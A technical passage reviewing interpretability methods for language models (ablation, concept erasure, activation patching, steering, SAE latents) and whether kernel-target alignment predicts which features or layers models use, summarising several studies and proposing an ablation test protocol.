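Ablation switches off part of a layer, such as a neuron or an attention head, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the model then does worse on a task that involves the concept, that part contributed to the task, at least on the tested inputs. However, the replacement value can affect the result. Suppose a neuron outputs 11 for positive reviews and 9 for negative ones, and the next layer subtracts 10. Real reviews then give 1 or −1, but setting the neuron to zero gives −10, so a change in behaviour may come from the unusual value rather than the missing concept. Setting the neuron to its average of 10 avoids this problem, but averaging several neurons at once can still create a combination that no real text produces.

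Ablation can also miss parts that the model uses. Suppose two heads each write the sentiment value, +1 or −1, and a later layer outputs the sign of their sum. Removing one head leaves the output unchanged because the other keeps the sign of the sum the same. Only removing both heads changes it, so a researcher who tested one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Concept erasure removes a concept from the activations without switching off a particular component. A linear method such as LEACE makes the class averages equal, which reduces the population score to zero. If the behaviour survives, the later layers did not need the linear form of the concept at that point, though they may still use a nonlinear trace of it or copy it from tokens that the researcher did not edit. If the behaviour changes, the cause may be a correlated property. In the earlier example of a layer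 whose only neuron outputs review length, erasing sentiment would also erase length, so a model that relied only on length would appear to have used sentiment.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) describes activation patching as replacing an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. A researcher could take an activation from a positive review, insert it while the model processes a negative one, and check whether the output becomes positive. The model produced the inserted values itself, but they may not fit with the rest of the run. Replacing the whole residual stream at every token is too broad a patch to be informative, because later layers receive nothing else and the output always matches the other review's. To test sentiment in particular, the researcher should take two otherwise similar reviews and swap only the component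 along the mean difference.

Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the output towards the concept. If the output changes, later layers can respond to that direction. They may not respond to it on ordinary text, since the added vector may be larger than any natural difference between inputs. Steering can also change much more than the target. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* reports that different dimensions of an activation control different output tokens, so steering a whole block promotes helpful and harmful tokens together.

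Despite these problems, interventions can show whether a network's output depends on a neuron when the alignment score cannot. In the earlier counterexample, only one of the two small networks has an output that depends on the first neuron. Replacing that neuron's activation with its average makes that network's output constant and leaves the other network's output unchanged.

### Features behind a probe and features behind the next token

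Palit and colleagues tested whether the computations that produce a probe's score also determine the next token. They used two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates each MLP's output as a sum of sparse features, some of which can come from earlier layers.

They used the mean difference as the probe direction. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe score and, separately, which contributed to the model's score for its most likely next token. Some features appeared in only one trace and others in both. They ablated each of these groups in turn and recorded the new probe score and how often the most likely next token changed.

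| Model and concept | Probe score before and after removing probe-only features | Token changed: probe-only removed | Token changed: output-only removed | Token changed: shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 → 41.3 | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.3 → −12.1 | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.4 → −16.4 | 0% | 92% | 17% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 → 29.8 | 25% | 100% | 67% |
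| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 → −0.10 | 0% | 100% | 78% |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 → 2.40 | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 → 0.39 | 0% | 100% | 58% |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0% | 100% | 17% |

In Gemma, removing the output-only features changed the probe score by less than 3% for every concept. The computations behind the probe score and the output were most clearly separated for toxicity and sentiment. They overlapped more for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features lowered the probe score by only 29% and changed a quarter of the tokens.

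The Llama results are harder to interpret. For sentiment, the probe score overshot zero and ended about five times as far away on the other side. For truthfulness, the probe was right only 55.2% of the time and the probe-only group had about 11 features, so there was little to remove.

The experiment's design favours a clean separation between probe features and output features. The probe-only group excludes every feature that the trace linked to the next token, so if removing the group leaves the token unchanged, this mainly shows that the tracing worked. The shared features are the most likely route for a concept to affect the output, and removing them changed the token in 17% to 78% of cases. The results tables include no random group of the same size for comparison. For toxicity in Gemma, the output-only group had about 347 features and the probe-only group about 190, so part of the difference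 in effect could come from group size.

The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, because a model might use its representation of toxicity several sentences later, when it responds to the text. Still, the experiment shows that activations can move a long way along the mean difference without changing the next token. Moving the activations of toxic texts towards the non-toxic average would reduce KTA at that layer just as sharply, again without visibly changing the next token.

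### Ablating heads that match known biology

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. He ranked its 324 attention heads by how well their attention between genes matched a database of known regulatory relationships. He then zeroed different groups of heads, including top-ranked and random ones, and measured how well the model's internal scores identified the genes that respond when researchers suppress another gene.

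| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

None of the changes from removing top-ranked heads was statistically significant, but the drop from removing random heads was. Kendiukhov also checked that the ablations affected the model, and found that removing top-ranked heads changed its raw outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. He concludes that the relevant information is spread redundantly across the network, so other parts can compensate for the removed heads.

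Depth may be another explanation. The match with the database was strongest in late layers, whereas random heads come from the whole network, and removing them can disturb every layer after them. Kendiukhov also reports an AUROC of 0.704 for the attention of layer 13 alone. If the ablation test used that layer as its readout, changes in later layers could not have affected the result. This would explain why removing all the heads in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly at its baseline.

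The differences are also small, with even the random heads lowering the AUROC by only 0.007. The study is therefore weak evidence that the top-ranked heads matter less than others. It more strongly supports the need to compare top-ranked heads with random heads from similar depths before treating a ranking by encoding as a ranking by importance.

### SAE latents that detect and latents that drive

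*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes two roles that an SAE latent can play. An input feature responds to particular tokens in the text, and an output feature makes the model more likely to produce particular tokens. The paper identifies the tokens associated with a latent by multiplying the latent's decoder vector by the model's output matrix and taking the 20 tokens with the highest values.

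The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that also appear in this list of 20. To calculate the output score, the researchers strongly amplified the latent while the model processed a neutral phrase, then measured how much the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list increased.

One study scored 100 randomly chosen latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between, and few latents scored high on both.

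One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did not bring the concept into the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words about hair. Amplifying it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, and amplifying it strongly made the model just repeat "hair".

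Steering can mislead because a test that only counts words related to the concept would give credit to both repetitive texts. Arad and colleagues therefore also measured how predictable each text was to another language model.

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score helps with steering on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered texts for the presence of the concept, fluency and instruction following. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, gains of 86% and 21%. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the benchmark's published ratings for SAEs, not their own unfiltered results. Filtering changes which concepts the average covers, so some of the gain could come from dropping difficult ones.

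KTA depends only on when a latent is active, so it can't be used to distinguish latents that detect a concept from latents that drive the output. If researchers rank the latents of an early layer by KTA, they will probably find good detectors that do little when amplified. Latents that drive the output may rank low if they become active just before a concept appears in the text, because the labels describe what the text already contains.

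### Steering at a fixed side effect

Steering directions are hard to compare because a stronger push usually changes other behaviour as well as the target behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared each direction's effect on the target behaviour at the strength where it produced a fixed amount of side effect. They measured the side effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention on 200 neutral sentences. This divergence is zero when the probabilities stay the same.

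The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words at the end of a review.

At each layer, the researchers tested a series of directions that ran from a covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference. In the main experiment, the best probing directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had 0.60 to 0.89. But the mean difference was better for steering truthfulness. The direction near the best probe had 21% to 64% of its effect when their side effects were equally large.

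The researchers repeated the comparison for both concepts at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of model, depth and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for probing. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering along the mean difference did not move the model towards true answers at all.

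For sentiment, a direction between the probe and the mean difference steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference when the researchers estimated the directions from long reviews and steered on shortened ones. When they used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The main result held in all three models.

A simple calculation predicted much of this pattern. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of the push along the mean difference affects behaviour, so a direction's effect depends on its cosine similarity with the mean difference and on how strong the push can be within the side-effect limit. Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 across 14 directions. In Gemma, however, the predictions were too low throughout. Gemma's mean difference has a large component useful for neither probing nor steering, which lowers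 its cosine similarity with every other direction.

In another experiment, the researchers steered the models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering along the mean difference raised the share of abstentions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering along a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. So most of the effect came from the mean-difference direction, and some came from disturbing answers that were easy to change.

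These experiments cover three models and a few concepts. For truthfulness and sentiment, they measure changes in likelihood, so a large effect may not change the model's answer. Interventions that cause equal divergence on neutral sentences may still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

### Choosing a layer to steer

Several steering methods choose layers by how well the activations separate the classes. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) ranks layers by probe accuracy and intervenes on the top few. It reports that middle layers tend to work best. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the steering vector as a classifier and steers only at layers where the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeds 0.7.

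That threshold is easy to pass by chance because the method calculates F1 on the same data that produced the vector. Suppose a layer has 100 directions of equal variance and a researcher assigns random labels to 200 texts, half of them positive. The mean difference would still classify about 76% of them correctly, for an F1 score of about 0.76, while a debiased KTA score would average zero.

Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep allows a direct comparison of probing and steering. The table gives the effect of steering along the mean difference at the layer with the best probe and at the layer where steering worked best. The units differ between the two concepts.

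| Concept and model | Layer with best probe | Steering effect there | Layer with best steering | Steering effect there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 14 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.46 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 16 | 0.56 | 14 | 0.60 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 24 | 0.38 | 21 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 14 | 0.85 | 28 | 1.14 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 18 | 1.05 | 28 | 1.36 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 21 | 0.73 | 24 | 0.97 |

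Steering at the layer with the best probe achieved 68% to 94% of the largest effect. But probe performance varied so little between layers that small errors could have led to a much worse choice of layer. For truthfulness in Gemma, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.968 at layer 21 and 0.964 at layer 27, while the steering effect fell from 0.56 to 0.05.

The side-effect limit differed between layers. For each layer, Sadeghi and Becker set it to the divergence that the mean difference caused at a standard strength. Some of the variation in steering between layers may therefore come from the different limits.

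*LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ranks layers by the sum of two scores, discriminability and consistency, calculated from the activations already used to build the steering vector. According to *TopoSteer* (2026), discriminability is the ratio of between-class to total variation along the steering direction, and consistency is how closely the shifts for individual examples align with that direction. *LayerNavigator* reports better results than existing strategies for choosing several layers at once.

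If the steering direction is the mean difference, this discriminability ratio is the KTA of a single feature, the activation's position along that direction. Unlike the whole layer's KTA, it excludes variation in other directions. In the earlier example with class averages 4 standard deviations apart, adding noise dimensions lowers the layer's KTA but leaves this ratio at 0.80. The success of *LayerNavigator* therefore offers some support for measuring separation along the mean difference, but not for using the whole layer's KTA. It also does not show how much the consistency term contributed.

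A single ranking of layers may not suit every input. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality and risky behaviour. They measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with the strength of steering. Using the best layer for each question instead of one fixed layer increased this slope by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

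These gains are an upper limit, since the researchers found the best layer for each question by trying every layer. They also trained a small network to predict the best layer from the question, and report that it consistently did better than a fixed layer. KTA gives one value per layer for a whole set of inputs, so researchers cannot use it to vary the layer by question unless they calculate it separately for different groups of inputs.

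### Could KTA predict where steering works?

Kernel-target alignment (KTA) might predict steering better than probe accuracy does, but this hypothesis is untested. The numerator of linear KTA depends on the length of the mean difference, and good steering directions lie closer to the mean difference than good probe directions do. KTA can also distinguish between layers where probes are all almost perfectly accurate.

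The hypothesis is also open to doubt because it compares layers, whereas Sadeghi and Becker compared directions within a layer. A direction that steers well at one layer need not steer better at another just because the mean difference there is longer. Gemma's mean difference also has a large component that does not help to steer, which would raise the numerator without adding to the effect.

The rescaled neuron from the earlier counterexample shows that the relation can even run the other way. The neuron outputs $ay$, its outgoing weight is $1/a$, and a second neuron outputs an unrelated property. Suppose a researcher pushes along the mean difference by 10% of the activation's length:

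| $a$ | Score | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.11 |

The layer with the higher score responds less because an intervention of the same size covers a smaller part of the gap between the classes. If the researcher instead adds the whole mean difference, the output changes by 2 in both layers. Any relation between KTA and steering therefore depends on how the researcher sets the steering strength.

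Researchers could test the hypothesis by calculating debiased KTA and probe accuracy at every layer, steering each layer along the mean difference with side effects held equal, and comparing how well each measure predicts how layers rank by steering effect. The comparison should also include the separation along the mean difference alone, since this simpler measure might account for any success of KTA.

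### A test of whether high-ranked features matter

The following protocol tests whether a model uses the features that KTA ranks highly. It applies to neurons, attention heads and SAE latents within one layer.

1. **Choose a behaviour that should depend on the concept.** For sentiment, this could be the difference in log-probability between the answers "positive" and "negative" when the model has to judge a review. Balance the reviews for length and other known confounding properties.
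2. **Rank the features on one set of inputs and run the interventions on another.**
3. **Form one high-ranked set, one low-ranked set and 99 random sets.** Give each the same number of features and a similar total variance, because removing more variance usually disturbs the model more. For SAE latents, measure the variance of their combined contribution to the layer.
4. **Replace each set's values with their averages.** Measure how far this moves the activations and recalculate the layer's score, to confirm that the intervention took hold.
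5. **Swap the set's values between matched positive and negative reviews.** If the model uses the features to represent sentiment, its answer should move towards the sentiment of the review that supplied the values. General damage to the model would not consistently produce this change.
6. **Measure side effects on neutral text and on an unrelated task.** If they differ between sets, scale the interventions so that the side effects match before comparing the target behaviour.
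7. **Compare the high-ranked set with the random ones.** Calculate a p-value as for shuffled labels, with the random sets in place of the shuffles. With 99 random sets, the smallest possible value is 0.01.
8. **If the high-ranked set has no effect, ablate it together with high-ranked sets in other layers.** This checks whether other parts of the network were compensating. Apply the same combined ablation to the random sets.

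To compare layers instead of features, researchers can remove or swap the component along the mean difference at each layer. A random direction is a weak control because it usually carries much less variance than the mean difference. A better control is a direction in the same layer with similar variance but no correlation with the concept. The comparison should also use layers at similar depths or account for depth.

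| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The high-ranked set has a larger effect than the low-ranked and random sets, and swaps move the answer in the expected direction | Supports use of the concept through these features |
| The high-ranked and random sets have similar effects | KTA did not identify features that matter more than others |
| The low-ranked set has a larger effect than the high-ranked one | The behaviour relies more on features that KTA misses, such as those that matter only in combination |
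| Only the combined ablation has an effect beyond that of random sets | Suggests that several parts of the network carry the concept redundantly |
| No set has an effect, even in the combined ablation | No evidence of use for this behaviour |

A positive result for one concept would support a claim only about that concept in that model. Showing whether KTA is a useful guide in general would require repeating the test on many concepts and several models, including high-scoring concepts that the model has no apparent reason to use. Researchers could then measure how often a higher score goes with a larger effect, and test whether probe accuracy or a simple difference in means predicts the effects just as well.
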